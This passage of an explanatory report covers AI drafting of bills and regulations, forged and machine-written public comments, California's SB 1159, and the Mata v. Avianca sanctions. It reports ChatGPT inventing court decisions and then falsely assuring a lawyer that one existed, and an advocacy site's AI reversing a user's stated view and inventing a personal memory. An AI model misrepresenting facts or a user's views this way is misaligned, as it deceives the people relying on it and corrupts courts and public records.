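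These accounts cover only errors that people noticed. Politico found no bill voted on by either chamber that was written entirely by AI. This is only mildly reassuring, because a bill written mostly by people could still contain a faulty clause from a chatbot. Staff also tend not to mention that they use AI, and one told Politico that it still feels taboo.

### Does fixing a draft take longer than writing one?

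One unnamed person who has advised the office on technology told Politico that it spends "more time trying to fix AI-drafted legislation" than it would need to draft the same bill from scratch. Other outlets made the claim sound better established when they repeated it. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* attributed it to Politico's "sources", in the plural, and The Next Web stated it as a fact in its introduction.

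Warren Burke, the current head of the office, gave it some support in March 2026, when he wrote in testimony that text from outside entities, human or computer, often takes significantly longer to review and revise. But that includes drafts by lobbyists and other people, and he did not say how much longer machine-written drafts take. He declined to comment for Politico's article.

The claim is still plausible. A staffer who asks counsel for "a tax credit for small farms" has made one decision and left the rest open, so counsel know what to ask. A complete bill from a chatbot may contain 20 decisions, and the text doesn't show which ones the member made. Porto Alegre's drafting section could not have told from the bill that the 30-day deadline wasn't Rosário's idea. A careful lawyer would have to ask about every detail like this, and the staffer may not know the answers. According to Engadget,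 Politico's sources said that staff who draft with AI are not forced to "learn the issue as deeply".

The lawyers have little time for this, according to Burke's figures. During the previous Congress, in 2023 and 2024, the office prepared 21,484 amendments and 30,494 bills, almost three times the 10,564 bills that members introduced. If its present 78 attorneys had shared that work equally, each would have prepared nearly four bills and more than two amendments every week.

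The office has 59 per cent more attorneys than it had in the Congress of 2019–2020. Their average experience has fallen by 22 per cent over the same period, probably partly because of the hiring, and 58 per cent of them now have less than ten years' service. *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel* (2025) gives the office's budget request for fiscal year 2026 as $18.4 million. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) treats the office's trouble as part of a much older decline in Congress's ability to make policy through its own institutions.

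The figures do not show that AI has caused a surge in requests. In the first 13 months of the present Congress, which began in January 2025, the office received 23,239 requests, 5.7 per cent more than the 21,979 it received in the same period two years earlier. The 72 per cent increase that Politico cited covers only the first 60 days, when requests rose from 3,271 to 5,623.

Excluding the first 60 days of each Congress, there were 18,708 requests in the earlier one and 17,616 in the present one, about 6 per cent fewer. If the counts are comparable, the main change was that members sent their requests sooner, which could have many causes. The totals end in early 2026, so they exclude any increase in the months before Politico's report. They also don't measure how long each request takes, which is what the complaint is about.

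In March, Burke described the effect of AI as still to come: "In the near term, we are bracing for AI to expand our workload."

Charlotte Lee of the company Granicus, who helped design the office's software for showing how a bill would change existing law, said that the office's lawyers can't use commercially available AI, while the members and interest groups who send them drafts can. A group of the office's staff is evaluating Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, for tasks such as legal research.

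In January 2026 the Republican Study Committee, a group of conservative House members, published a plan for $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts that it had prepared with its own AI tool, the "Byrd Bot." The tool is meant to generate legislation that complies with the Senate's Byrd Rule, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026). That rule applies to budget bills that can pass the Senate by a simple majority, and requires each provision to affect the budget. A tool built around one rule may avoid some mistakes that a general chatbot makes, but a provision that complies with the Byrd Rule can still be badly drafted, so its definitions and references still need checking.

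### "Claude responded:"

In summer 2026 Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican representative from Florida, filed one of hundreds of amendments to the annual defence bill. The summary her office attached began with a garbled line that included a time stamp and the words "Claude responded:". A staffer had copied the chatbot's answer and its label into the public record, according to The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*.

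Luna wrote, "Not a shocker. Most staff use it." She said she had not used AI to write the amendment itself, and later said she had told her staff to double check.

A summary has no legal force, but it can strongly influence members who have hundreds of amendments to consider and little time to read them. The stray words suggest that nobody in the office read even the summary's first line carefully before filing it, though they do not show that the summary misdescribed the amendment. If the staffer had copied the text without the label, outsiders would probably never have known that a chatbot was involved.

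Luna had broken no House rule. The House's guidance, which grew out of a private meeting in 2024 with about 150 chiefs of staff, allows staff to use approved chatbots for official work, so they may use one to help write a bill. It forbids them to enter sensitive information, such as constituents' details, or to use AI to create deepfakes, make personnel decisions or finalise legislation.

Staff can easily satisfy this rule without reviewing anything. A staffer who corrects one comma in a chatbot's draft and sends it on has arguably finalised it himself. The guidance would be more effective if it required someone to read the whole text and be able to explain each provision.

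Staff who break the rules can lose their jobs or their access to AI tools, and can face fines and imprisonment. But nobody The Washington Post interviewed knew of a case in which the House or Senate had disciplined anyone, and people familiar with House operations knew of no enforcement action by the chief administrative officer. The officer's spokesperson would not comment on potential cases, so a confidential one could exist. Detection depends largely on staff reporting themselves or their colleagues.

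Most staffers said they didn't know the rules. A former senior Republican aide called his office's approach "a free-for-all". Wilson (2026), who trains congressional staff to use AI, told a House subcommittee in March that staff in every session say they are "unsure of what is permitted". Wilson added that the House's AI Center of Excellence had operated without dedicated staff or funding.

Offices can set stricter rules. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, lets her staff use AI to streamline their work but not to generate final products such as speeches. She requires training and carries out unannounced spot checks, which at least make someone responsible for looking for violations.

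### Legislatures with few staff

A member of Congress has aides to read a draft and legislative counsel to rewrite it. Many state legislators have much less help, which makes a chatbot more useful to them and its mistakes harder to catch.

Amber Hulse, a South Dakota state senator, told The Washington Post that she uses AI for almost everything, including researching policy and writing speeches and legislation. The state's senators have no full-time staff, so without AI she would have to do the work herself, leave it undone or rely on others, including lobbyists, who are often glad to supply a draft.

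Monique Priestley, a Democratic member of the Vermont House, also works without paid staff. She puts draft bills into a language model, asks about particular provisions and considers the revisions it suggests. While she was researching how other states protect the data they hold, a model pointed her to a California law. She then asked the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, whether it had worked on such laws, and introduced a bill based on California's.

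Unlike Rosário, Priestley could check what the model gave her, because anyone can read the California law and people who know it can describe its effects. Priestley also has another person look at her proposals. She told McQue that she didn't know how many colleagues were "just blindly asking ChatGPT for things".

She also passed on a worry from policy staff that a lobbyist could use AI to write an amendment and hand it to a committee's chair, and that the committee could adopt it without sending it to legislative counsel. A provision could then become law without any lawyer having read it. Priestley knew of no case of this happening. Lobbyists could do the same with amendments they wrote themselves, but a chatbot lets people without legal training produce text that looks professional enough to adopt.

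The Kansas House voted on 113 bills in two days in February 2026, and several legislators told the Kansas News Service, a collaboration of public radio stations, that the pace was one reason for using chatbots. Some use them to summarise a bill before a hearing or vote. This affects human review itself, because the summary a legislator reads may leave out an important clause. Stephanie Sawyer Clayton, a Democratic representative who prefers to read testimony herself, said that the legislature already employs people to write summaries.

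Altaf Uddin, the Kansas Legislature's chief information technology officer, thinks AI should stay out of bill drafting for the foreseeable future. He said that "dropping a 'not' or adding a 'not'" can change what a bill means.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, is less worried. He told McQue that 20-year-old interns write a lot of legislation and that AI "might be an improvement on some of them". More senior staff and the members then vet these drafts, so there are many chances to correct them. His argument is strong for Congress, which has such staff, but weaker for legislators who have none. He does worry that even competent machine drafts may steer lawmakers towards past practice when a problem calls for something new, because the models learned from existing laws.

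### The US Transportation Department's plan

Regulations usually pass more checkpoints than bills do, and an agency's own specialists write them. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to use its version of Google's Gemini for much of that writing. ProPublica based its account on department records and interviews with six employees.

In December the department had demonstrated how Gemini could help write regulations to more than 100 employees, including senior lawyers and staff who write rules. According to one person who attended, the presenter said Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work and staff would do the rest. At a meeting in January the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said a rule should take 30 days to go from an idea to a complete draft ready for OIRA, the White House office that reviews significant rules. Getting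 a draft out of Gemini "shouldn't take you more than 20 minutes", he said.

The department's main argument for drafting with chatbots is speed. Complex regulations can take months or years to write and revise, and a hazard can persist while a safety rule is being prepared. The department also has fewer people to do the work. It had lost a net total of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Donald Trump returned to office, including more than 100 attorneys. Supporters argue that much of the writing is routine and that staff would still correct the drafts.

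The demonstration gave a poor impression of how that would work. The presenter asked the audience for a topic and entered some keywords, and Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency publishes a planned rule. One employee recalled that it appeared to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, which is the part people would have to obey.

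According to another employee, the presenter said that most of the text in the preambles of such documents is "word salad" that Gemini could easily produce. But an agency uses the preamble to explain why it chose a rule, and judges can strike down a rule if that explanation is poor, even if the rule itself might have been defensible.

Three attendees said the presenter was not very concerned about hallucinations because staff would catch them. One employee concluded that the department's rule writers would become proofreaders of "this machine product". Proofreading can catch a misspelt word or a missing section, but checking whether a braking distance in a rule is safe requires knowing where the number came from, which a fluent draft doesn't show.

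The meeting notes quote Zerzan as wanting rules that were "good enough", rather than excellent or even very good. He also said, "We're flooding the zone." His "good enough" standard is close to what Simon called satisficing, but it doesn't specify who decides what is good enough or how. The department's rules cover the safety of aircraft, gas pipelines and trains carrying toxic chemicals. Mike Horton, its former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having "a high school intern" write the rules, and warned that people would get hurt.

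Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, thought it made sense to try such tools, though "with a lot of skepticism". She said that producing a lot of words does not add up to a high-quality government decision.

Zerzan's 30 days would shorten only the first stage. Later checkpoints, including OIRA's review and public comment, would remain and could catch a bad rule. But they could become slower or more superficial if the department sent OIRA several times as many drafts, as "flooding the zone" implies.

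The department had already used AI to draft one rule for the Federal Aviation Administration, according to an employee briefed on the matter. The rule was still unpublished in January 2026. ProPublica did not identify it, so readers can't tell from the report whether the rule has since been proposed or finalised. The detector study by Atkinson and O'Bryan doesn't show this either, because its Federal Register sample consisted of documents about AI.

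It is also unclear how far the plan extends beyond this department. Zerzan called it "the first agency that is fully enabled to use AI to draft rules", but four senior technology officials in the administration told ProPublica that they knew of no such plans at other agencies. McQue reports that the Department of Education is experimenting with using AI to help draft regulations.

### Virginia's review tool

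In July 2025, Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, ordered all state agencies to use software from Vulcan Technologies, a company founded that year, as part of an effort to cut regulation by one-third. The software scans existing regulations and guidance documents for passages that agencies could streamline, according to McQue. Vulcan says its platform can also draft statutes and regulations with supporting citations.

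The reason for a requirement often lies outside the rule's text, for example in a federal funding condition or the report on an old accident. Suggesting cuts may seem safer than writing new rules because a person can compare each suggestion with the existing text, but a reviewer who sees only a long, seemingly redundant paragraph may approve its removal without learning why an earlier official put it there. A numerical target for cuts adds pressure to accept the suggestion.

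## Can machine-generated public comments change a regulation?

Once an agency has proposed a rule, the public can usually comment on it. In June 2025 a Southern California air pollution board voted down rules on gas heaters after receiving more than 20,000 emails against them. The emails came through a company that sells AI writing tools, and three people later told the board's staff they knew nothing about the messages sent in their names. Nobody has shown that a machine wrote the emails or that the emails decided the vote, though the case is now a standard example of AI changing a regulation.

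### Machine writing, bulk sending and missing consent

News reports about such campaigns often confuse three properties of comments. A comment is machine-written if a language model produced its text. It belongs to a bulk campaign if an organisation arranges for many people to send similar messages. It is unauthorised if someone files it under another person's name without that person's consent.

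AI drafting, bulk campaigns and forged signatures can each occur without the others. A tenant can have a chatbot turn her notes into a comment and file it under her own name. A charity can run a bulk campaign without AI by asking its members to sign a form letter. A forger can write a single letter without AI and sign a neighbour's name.

A British service called Objector writes planning objections by machine with residents' consent. It scans planning applications for grounds of objection, ranks them as high, medium or low impact, and writes letters for residents to submit, according to a news report quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026).

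Consent can also be doubtful. In August 2026 a documentary researcher tried the website of Neighbors for Strong Communities, a group campaigning for Paramount's takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery. The researcher typed a message thanking California's Attorney General for trying to block the merger. The site's AI tool produced a letter that urged him to drop his opposition and included an invented memory of struggling to find work, as told in The Contrarian's *I Typed ‘Block the Merger.’ AI Revised it to ‘Drop Your Opposition.’* The site let people review a letter before sending it, but someone in a hurry could have approved one that reversed their own opinion. The group's spokesperson admitted that this "should not have happened", and the survey behind the tool later closed, according to The Contrarian's *Before Astroturfing for Paramount, Did This Firm Flack for Flock?*

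### Arguments and head counts

US federal agencies must respond to significant comments, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015). Courts generally treat a comment as significant when it makes a relevant point that would cast doubt on the rule if correct. It doesn't matter how many people make the point.

Suppose an agency proposes quarterly safety tests for small boilers. Ten thousand people write "I oppose this rule", and one engineer shows that each test would cost more than the boiler. The agency can answer the ten thousand in one sentence, but if it ignores the engineer's point, a court may strike down the rule. The agency would have to answer that point even if the engineer had used a chatbot to write the comment.

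The number of comments can still matter politically, because presidents choose agency heads and members of Congress watch what agencies do. But an agency can't defend a weak rule in court by showing that most commenters supported it.

Local boards have more freedom to respond to the number of comments they receive. The federal procedure does not apply to them, and their members are often politicians who want to know what voters think. A large number of letters used to be some evidence of that, because writing one took effort. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, argues in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* that if AI reduces the effort to zero, officials can no longer tell what matters to the public. Form letters and one-click petitions had already removed much of the effort, but officials could recognise those by their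 identical wording.

### The 2017 net neutrality comments

The largest known case of fake comments predates chatbots. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. It received more than 22 million comments. New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, investigated them and reported in *Fake Comments* (2021) that nearly 18 million were fake.

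Fake comments supported both sides. Broadband companies funded a campaign for repeal that sent more than 8.5 million comments. The campaign hired lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details for marketing, to sign up supporters, but most of the lead generators invented the consent they were supposed to obtain. The Attorney General did not find that the broadband companies knew of the fraud. Another 9.3 million fake comments under made-up identities supported the existing rules. A 19-year-old college student submitted most of those with automated software.

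The FCC's repeal of the rules in December 2017 is weak evidence that the industry's campaign worked, though The Contrarian treats it as proof. The FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, had already voted against the rules in 2015, when he was an ordinary commissioner. The comments may have given him political cover, but they weren't needed to persuade him.

### Max Weiss's experiment

Software generated many of the 2017 comments by substituting phrases in templates, so analysts could find them by looking for repeated patterns. Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, tested whether a language model could write comments without such patterns in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* (2019).

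Idaho had asked the federal government for a waiver, or permission to depart from the usual rules of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Weiss trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on comments about previous waivers. In four days in October 2019, his program wrote and submitted 1,001 comments through the federal website, 55.3 per cent of the 1,810 the government received. Many made relevant arguments about the proposal's cost, its paperwork and the number of people who would lose coverage.

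Weiss then recruited 108 people through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, gave them practice in telling human comments from machine-written ones, and asked them to sort a sample. They were right 49.63 per cent of the time, about the same as random guessing.

These readers were not Medicaid officials, who might have noticed mistakes about the programme, but officials normally read comments for their arguments and have little reason to wonder who wrote them. Weiss told the agency what he had done and withdrew his comments before they could affect the decision, so the experiment shows only that fake comments can get into the record unnoticed.

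### The Southern California gas heater rules

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Its staff spent nearly two years preparing Rules 1111 and 1121, on gas furnaces and water heaters. The rules set sales targets for electric heat pumps, rising from 30 per cent of heaters in 2027 to 90 per cent in 2036. Manufacturers would also have paid a fee of $50 to $500 for each gas appliance they sold, according to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* People could still have bought gas heaters, probably at a higher price.

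The district expected the rules, once fully in effect, to keep six tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides out of the air each day. It estimated that they would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths and more than 10,000 new cases of asthma.

The board usually receives a handful of comments on an agenda item, but it received more than 20,000 emails opposing these rules. The emails were sent through CiviClick, a Washington company that calls itself an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". On 6 June 2025 the board rejected the rules by 7 to 5 and sent them back to a committee.

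Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant who had hired CiviClick, took credit for the campaign in a sponsored article that August. He is a partner at California Strategies, a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra. Sempra's subsidiary Southern California Gas opposed the rules. Klink did not answer questions about who paid for the campaign or how much it cost, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026), the February investigation that made the case widely known.

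Klink said in a statement to the newspaper that the district's staff had done a poor job of telling residents what the rules would cost. He said CiviClick had explained the cost and made it easy for residents to write to the board. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, had said in the sponsored article that the company contacted more than half a million people from its database. If so, it obtained about one email for every 25 people it contacted.

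### Who wrote the emails?

The first version of the newspaper's story, republished by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, did not explain how the campaign had used AI, and CiviClick had not answered the reporter's questions. After the newspaper's story ran, Clevinger said that AI did not write the letters in this campaign. He added that other customers were using the company's writing tool and that parts of the product use AI to help describe campaigns. Citing confidentiality agreements, he would not say how the company had produced the emails or found the people who supposedly sent them.

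His denial is hard to assess, because CiviClick has an obvious interest in making it and outsiders can't inspect the company's records. But critics have no direct evidence that a language model wrote the emails, and many of them ignored the denial. In March 2026 the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) still described the emails as "AI-generated". ("Astroturf" means a paid campaign that imitates a grassroots one.) A group of local government associations wrote to state legislators that the consultant had used AI tools to generate the emails.

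There is better evidence that some emails were sent without the consent of the people named on them. The district's staff became suspicious and wrote to 172 people whose names were on comments. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a message and three said they knew nothing about it. Clevinger suggested that the three might have forgotten after nearly a year.

If those five people were a random sample of everyone named on the emails, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share sent without the person's knowledge would run from about 15 to 95 per cent. They were probably not a random sample, because someone alarmed by a letter they never wrote has more reason to reply, although others in the same position may have taken the district's message for spam. For the 172 as a whole, the check establishes only that at least two people sent their emails and three denied doing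 so. The district itself concluded that five replies were too few to judge the whole batch.

*Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments*, a 2026 Los Angeles Times opinion article, said that a majority of respondents had denied sending the comments. That is correct, but there were only five respondents, and readers who don't know this will probably imagine many more.

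Staff also noticed that one email thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule his own agency had written. Several other messages appeared to be from different people but came from a single CiviClick address. The shared address could be innocent, since a platform may send emails for people who fill in a form. The thanks to Nastri suggests that whoever wrote the text didn't know who he was or didn't check it, but a person could make that mistake as easily as a machine.

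A coalition of groups that supported the rules has put the comments online in a searchable database, *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?*, so residents can look for their names. The database could produce better evidence than the staff's five replies, though the people who report a problem will again be self-selected.

In February 2026, environmental and health groups asked California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate. In March, 22 state and local officials repeated the request to Bonta and four district attorneys. Takemura reported that there was no formal investigation at that point. In August, Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club was still calling for officials to hold people accountable for any laws the campaigns had broken.

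### Did the emails decide the vote?

Unnamed agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink went further in the sponsored article, saying the emails "made a massive difference in turning the tide". Neither source is neutral, since Klink was helping to advertise the service he had used and people at the agency had just seen two years of work rejected. The district's spokeswoman said she could not comment on whether the campaign had influenced the board.

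Janet Nguyen, who voted against the rules, said they would unnecessarily penalise people by making household appliances more expensive. She may have held that opinion before any email arrived, or 20,000 emails about high costs may have helped persuade her.

According to Klink, almost 40 local governments, almost 100 business and community groups and a Democratic candidate for governor also opposed the rules. Southern California Gas and its allies had encouraged mayors and other officials to write letters, testify and pass resolutions. About 250 people joined the June meeting, in person or online, and many of the opponents among them worried about the cost of upgrading their homes and the strain on the power grid.

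The board also faced a legal threat from Bill Essayli, the US Attorney in Los Angeles, who warned in the weeks before the vote that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. Board members had reason to take this seriously, because in 2023 a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings.

The rules would have passed only if at least two of the seven opponents had switched their votes, since one switch would have produced a tie. The emails may have changed two votes, but members were already hearing from mayors, businesses and a federal prosecutor, and could well have voted the same way without the emails. The emails may also have affected the result in combination with this other opposition, by making the mayors' objections look popular.

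A fair test of whether the emails changed the vote would require comparing it with similar votes that drew no mass campaign, or at least asking each member when they decided. So far, the case shows that a consultant can get 20,000 emails to a local board without the staff being able to establish who sent them.

### The Bay Area and North Carolina

Air regulators in the San Francisco Bay Area received similar letters about a rule that would phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. A project of the Bay Area Council, a business group, ran the campaign through Speak4, a platform that advertises AI-written letters. The San Francisco Chronicle found ten people who said they had not written the letters sent in their names. The organisers denied using AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026).

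Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that the software company sent at least 85 letters and that in spring 2026 the regulators' staff recommended delaying the rule by a year. The Council claimed the recommendation as a victory. Green found that the oil company Chevron, a member of the Council, gave the Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The Council did not say what the money was for. Takemura dates the disputed emails to 2025, so the payment came after them, though it could have supported later parts of the campaign.

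The forgery allegations are somewhat stronger here than in Southern California, because the Chronicle identified ten people, at least one of whom spoke publicly. But the evidence of influence is weaker, since staff can recommend a delay for many reasons and 85 letters is not an overwhelming number.

In North Carolina, CiviClick sent emails to local politicians in support of a gas pipeline expansion. Two county commissioners replied to apparent constituents, who had not sent the emails and did not know what the commissioners were talking about. Replying to senders works as a check when a politician gets a few dozen emails. It would take an office weeks to do this for 20,000, and the Southern California staff's experience suggests that most people would never answer.

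### Which comments change federal rules?

Researchers have studied the influence of comments on US federal agencies for about three decades. Yackee and Yackee (2006) concluded that comments from businesses influenced final rules but that other comments did not. Love (2026) examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that when an agency cited a comment, it did not change the rule in response about two-thirds of the time. An agency can therefore answer a comment, as the law requires, and leave the rule unchanged.

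*Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) looked more closely at 36 Environmental Protection Agency rulemakings between 2010 and 2022. Fan and Yao divided each rule into individual obligations, such as a deadline, an emission limit or a duty to report. They used the language model GPT-5 to identify which obligations each comment addressed and whether it supported or opposed them. When they classified 100 pairs of comments and obligations themselves, without seeing the model's answers, their results largely matched. They then used separate software to compare the proposed and final texts and determine whether the agency had kept, reworded, changed or dropped each obligation.

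The analysis covered 70,075 comments and 12,243 proposed obligations. An obligation counts as revised if the agency did anything other than keep it.

| Proposed obligations | Number | Revised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Addressed by five or more commenters | 168 | 69.0 |
| Addressed by fewer than five, or by none | 12,075 | 51.5 |
| Opposed by at least one commenter | 212 | 62.3 |
| Supported by at least one commenter | 312 | 68.3 |

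Obligations that attracted more comments were more likely to change. But controversial rules may attract more comments and also change more for other reasons. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rulemaking, the odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for the heavily commented ones, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.83 to 2.87. Since that range includes 1, the comments may have had no effect.

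About a third of the comments that addressed an obligation were near-identical form letters. The overall association was no weaker when each group of form letters was counted as a single comment, so it doesn't seem to depend on the number of copies.

The opposed obligations changed slightly less often than the supported ones, though the difference could be due to chance. Fan and Yao take this as evidence that agencies don't simply follow the majority, since one might then expect opposed obligations to change more often. The evidence is weak because their measure records only whether the text changed, not how. A limit that the agency relaxed after complaints and one that it tightened at supporters' request both count as revised. The two groups also overlap, since an obligation can have both supporters and opponents.

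Commenters addressed only 684 obligations, or 5.6 per cent of the total, and agencies made most of their revisions to obligations that nobody had addressed. Agencies also change drafts because of White House review, lawsuits or their own second thoughts, and lobbyists can meet officials privately before an agency publishes a proposal.

Nearly all of these comments predate ChatGPT, so the study can't measure the effect of machine-written ones. It does suggest a use for language models other than producing more comments. A proposed rule can run to 200 pages, and a small business or residents' group may be unable to find the one deadline that would hurt it. A language model could help it find that deadline and draft a specific objection. If the objection is sound, the agency has to answer it, whereas it can answer a thousand copies of a general complaint with a single response. A company with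 an AI tool could also produce hundreds of specific objections, some resting on fabricated citations, and leave agency staff to work out which are real.

### Identity checks and disclosure

Identity checks address missing consent. The Southern California district is considering a secure online portal and a system requiring human verification for every comment. The Bay Area regulators have indicated they may replace email with a web form.

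One light check would be to ask commenters for their postcode and their stake in the issue, such as whether someone commenting on bike lanes cycles regularly. Nader Afzalan, a Berkeley professor who also runs a company, suggested both questions to Planning Magazine. But a campaign with a database of residents probably already has their postcodes, and anyone can falsely claim to cycle.

A stronger check would be to email each commenter a link and count the comment only after they click it. This would stop a campaign from using a person's real email address without their knowledge, though not from creating new addresses. It would also lose genuine comments. If the Southern California district had counted only the emails that senders confirmed in its survey, it would have kept two out of 172. More people would presumably respond to a link that arrived right after they commented, but some would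 miss it or mistake it for spam.

Requiring identity documents would make forgery even harder, but it could also deter more real people from commenting. Kelly Hickler, a planner interviewed by Planning Magazine, points out that online commenting opened the process to carers, shift workers and people with disabilities or limited mobility. Some of them may stay away if they have to hand over personal data that could leak. A tenant who wants to complain about a landlord, or an employee who knows that a factory is breaking the rules, may also have good reason to stay anonymous.

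The case for identity checks is stronger for a local board that considers how many residents object than for a federal agency that has to assess arguments. Federal agencies generally accept anonymous comments, which can still contain sound technical arguments.

Another option is to make people disclose when AI wrote a comment. Officials would learn little from this about whether the named person agrees with the comment, and a human-written form letter with forged signatures would need no label. Honest commenters would be the most likely to comply. If officials discounted labelled comments, they would penalise people who use a chatbot because they write poorly or in a second language.

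Doing nothing also harms genuine commenters. Plummer told the magazine that the more AI comments there are, "the less credible all comments in general will become". An official who dislikes residents' comments may now find it convenient to suspect that AI wrote them.

### California's SB 1159

Cabaldon introduced Senate Bill 1159 the day after the Los Angeles Times published its investigation. The Assembly passed the bill 74 to 0, and the Senate approved the final version 37 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). The governor signed it on 30 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sheppard's *California Government Access Law Amendments* (2026).

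The law first establishes that an AI system is not a "person" or a "member of the public" under seven California laws on public records, open meetings, rulemaking and environmental review. An agency therefore has no duties under those laws to a program that submits comments on its own behalf. This does little to address campaigns like those in California, which sent emails under the names of real people.

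A second provision deals with such emails directly. As reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), it forbids anyone to "knowingly use artificial intelligence to falsely represent" that a real person contacted an agency. The ban applies only when AI is used, so if Clevinger is right that no AI wrote the Southern California letters, it might not have covered that campaign even if every signature had been false. CiviClick supports the law and says it already complies.

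The word "knowingly" narrows the ban further. If a company pays a consultant, who pays a platform, which buys a list of names, the company may not know that the consent is missing, as with the broadband companies in 2017. The provision also sets no penalty, so its effect may depend on whether prosecutors can use it alongside older laws on fraud or identity theft.

Agencies may use "disclosure verification tools" to find out whether AI is present. According to the committee's analysis, the state's AI Transparency Act requires large AI developers to provide such tools for audio, images and video. The tools could help a city council that suspects a speaker at an online meeting is a deepfake, but they wouldn't identify a machine-written email.

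Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, two civil liberties groups, opposed the bill in June 2026, arguing that it would hinder public participation and do little about fraud. The committee then proposed amendments that added the ban on false representation and protected people who use AI for their own comments. The protection applies only if the "volume and frequency" of their messages are reasonably consistent with ordinary human participation, but the law sets no numerical limit. A resident with a disability who uses a chatbot to comment on every item before her city council may be doing what open-meeting laws are meant to allow, but an official could decide that she is writing more than an ordinary person would.

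## How do invented citations get into court papers, and who catches them?

American lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions, and since 2023 hundreds of them have cited decisions, or quotations from decisions, that don't exist. These invented citations get into court filings even though a filing has a named signer and usually an opponent who is paid to find its faults. A fake public comment gets less scrutiny because it can go unnoticed among thousands of others.

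### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked a federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the suit because he had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline.

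Schwartz had practised only in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he took for a "super search engine". In *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, the judge, Castel (2023), used Schwartz's saved prompts to trace what happened next. Schwartz first told the chatbot to argue that bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing, and it gave a general answer without citing any cases. He then asked it to "provide case law in support", and later to "show me more cases". Both prompts were worded as if such cases existed, and ChatGPT invented them.

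One invented decision was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly from a federal appeals court. It listed three real judges, but its docket number and its volume and page citation each belonged to another case. The text began as a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, changed into a complaint by Anish Varghese about an overbooked flight, and stopped without a conclusion. Another invented decision cited itself as precedent.

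Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the paper and filed it on 1 March. LoDuca had read it for flow and grammar but hadn't looked up any of the cases. Schwartz searched for the full text of *Varghese* at some point and couldn't find it. He told the judge he had assumed the case was unpublished or hard to get.

Avianca's lawyers replied on 15 March that they could not locate most of the cases, and listed seven of them. LoDuca forwarded this reply to Schwartz without reading it, and neither man withdrew the filing. Castel then searched for the cases himself, failed to find several, and ordered LoDuca to file copies.

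The lawyers then relied on ChatGPT again. On 25 April LoDuca signed an affidavit, written by Schwartz, that attached excerpts generated by ChatGPT and presented them as the decisions. The affidavit said they might be incomplete because they came from an unnamed "online database", and admitted that one case could not be found.

Schwartz also asked ChatGPT, which had given him *Varghese*, whether the case was real. It answered that the case existed and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal databases. His first account to the court implied that he had asked before filing, but he later said he had asked only after he became suspicious.

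The lawyers first admitted on 25 May what had happened, after Castel ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not be punished. In June Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two men and their firm jointly. He also made them write to Mata and to every judge ChatGPT named as the author of a fake opinion. If they had admitted it in March or April, he wrote, the record "would look quite different".

Even the lawyers' own counsel listed three of the fake cases among the authorities in their brief against the sanctions, then noticed the mistake and corrected it.

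### The duty behind a signature

Castel punished the two lawyers under Rule 11, by which the signer of a court paper certifies a reasonable inquiry into its law and facts. He did not object to lawyers using a reliable AI tool. A lawyer can get the law wrong without breaking the rule, but LoDuca broke it because he made no inquiry. He trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years, and that did not count as an inquiry because he knew Schwartz was unfamiliar with federal law.

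The duty continues after filing. Since 1993 the rule has also covered "later advocating" a paper, so a lawyer who learns that a case can't be found and keeps relying on it breaks the rule again. The lawyer's firm normally shares responsibility.

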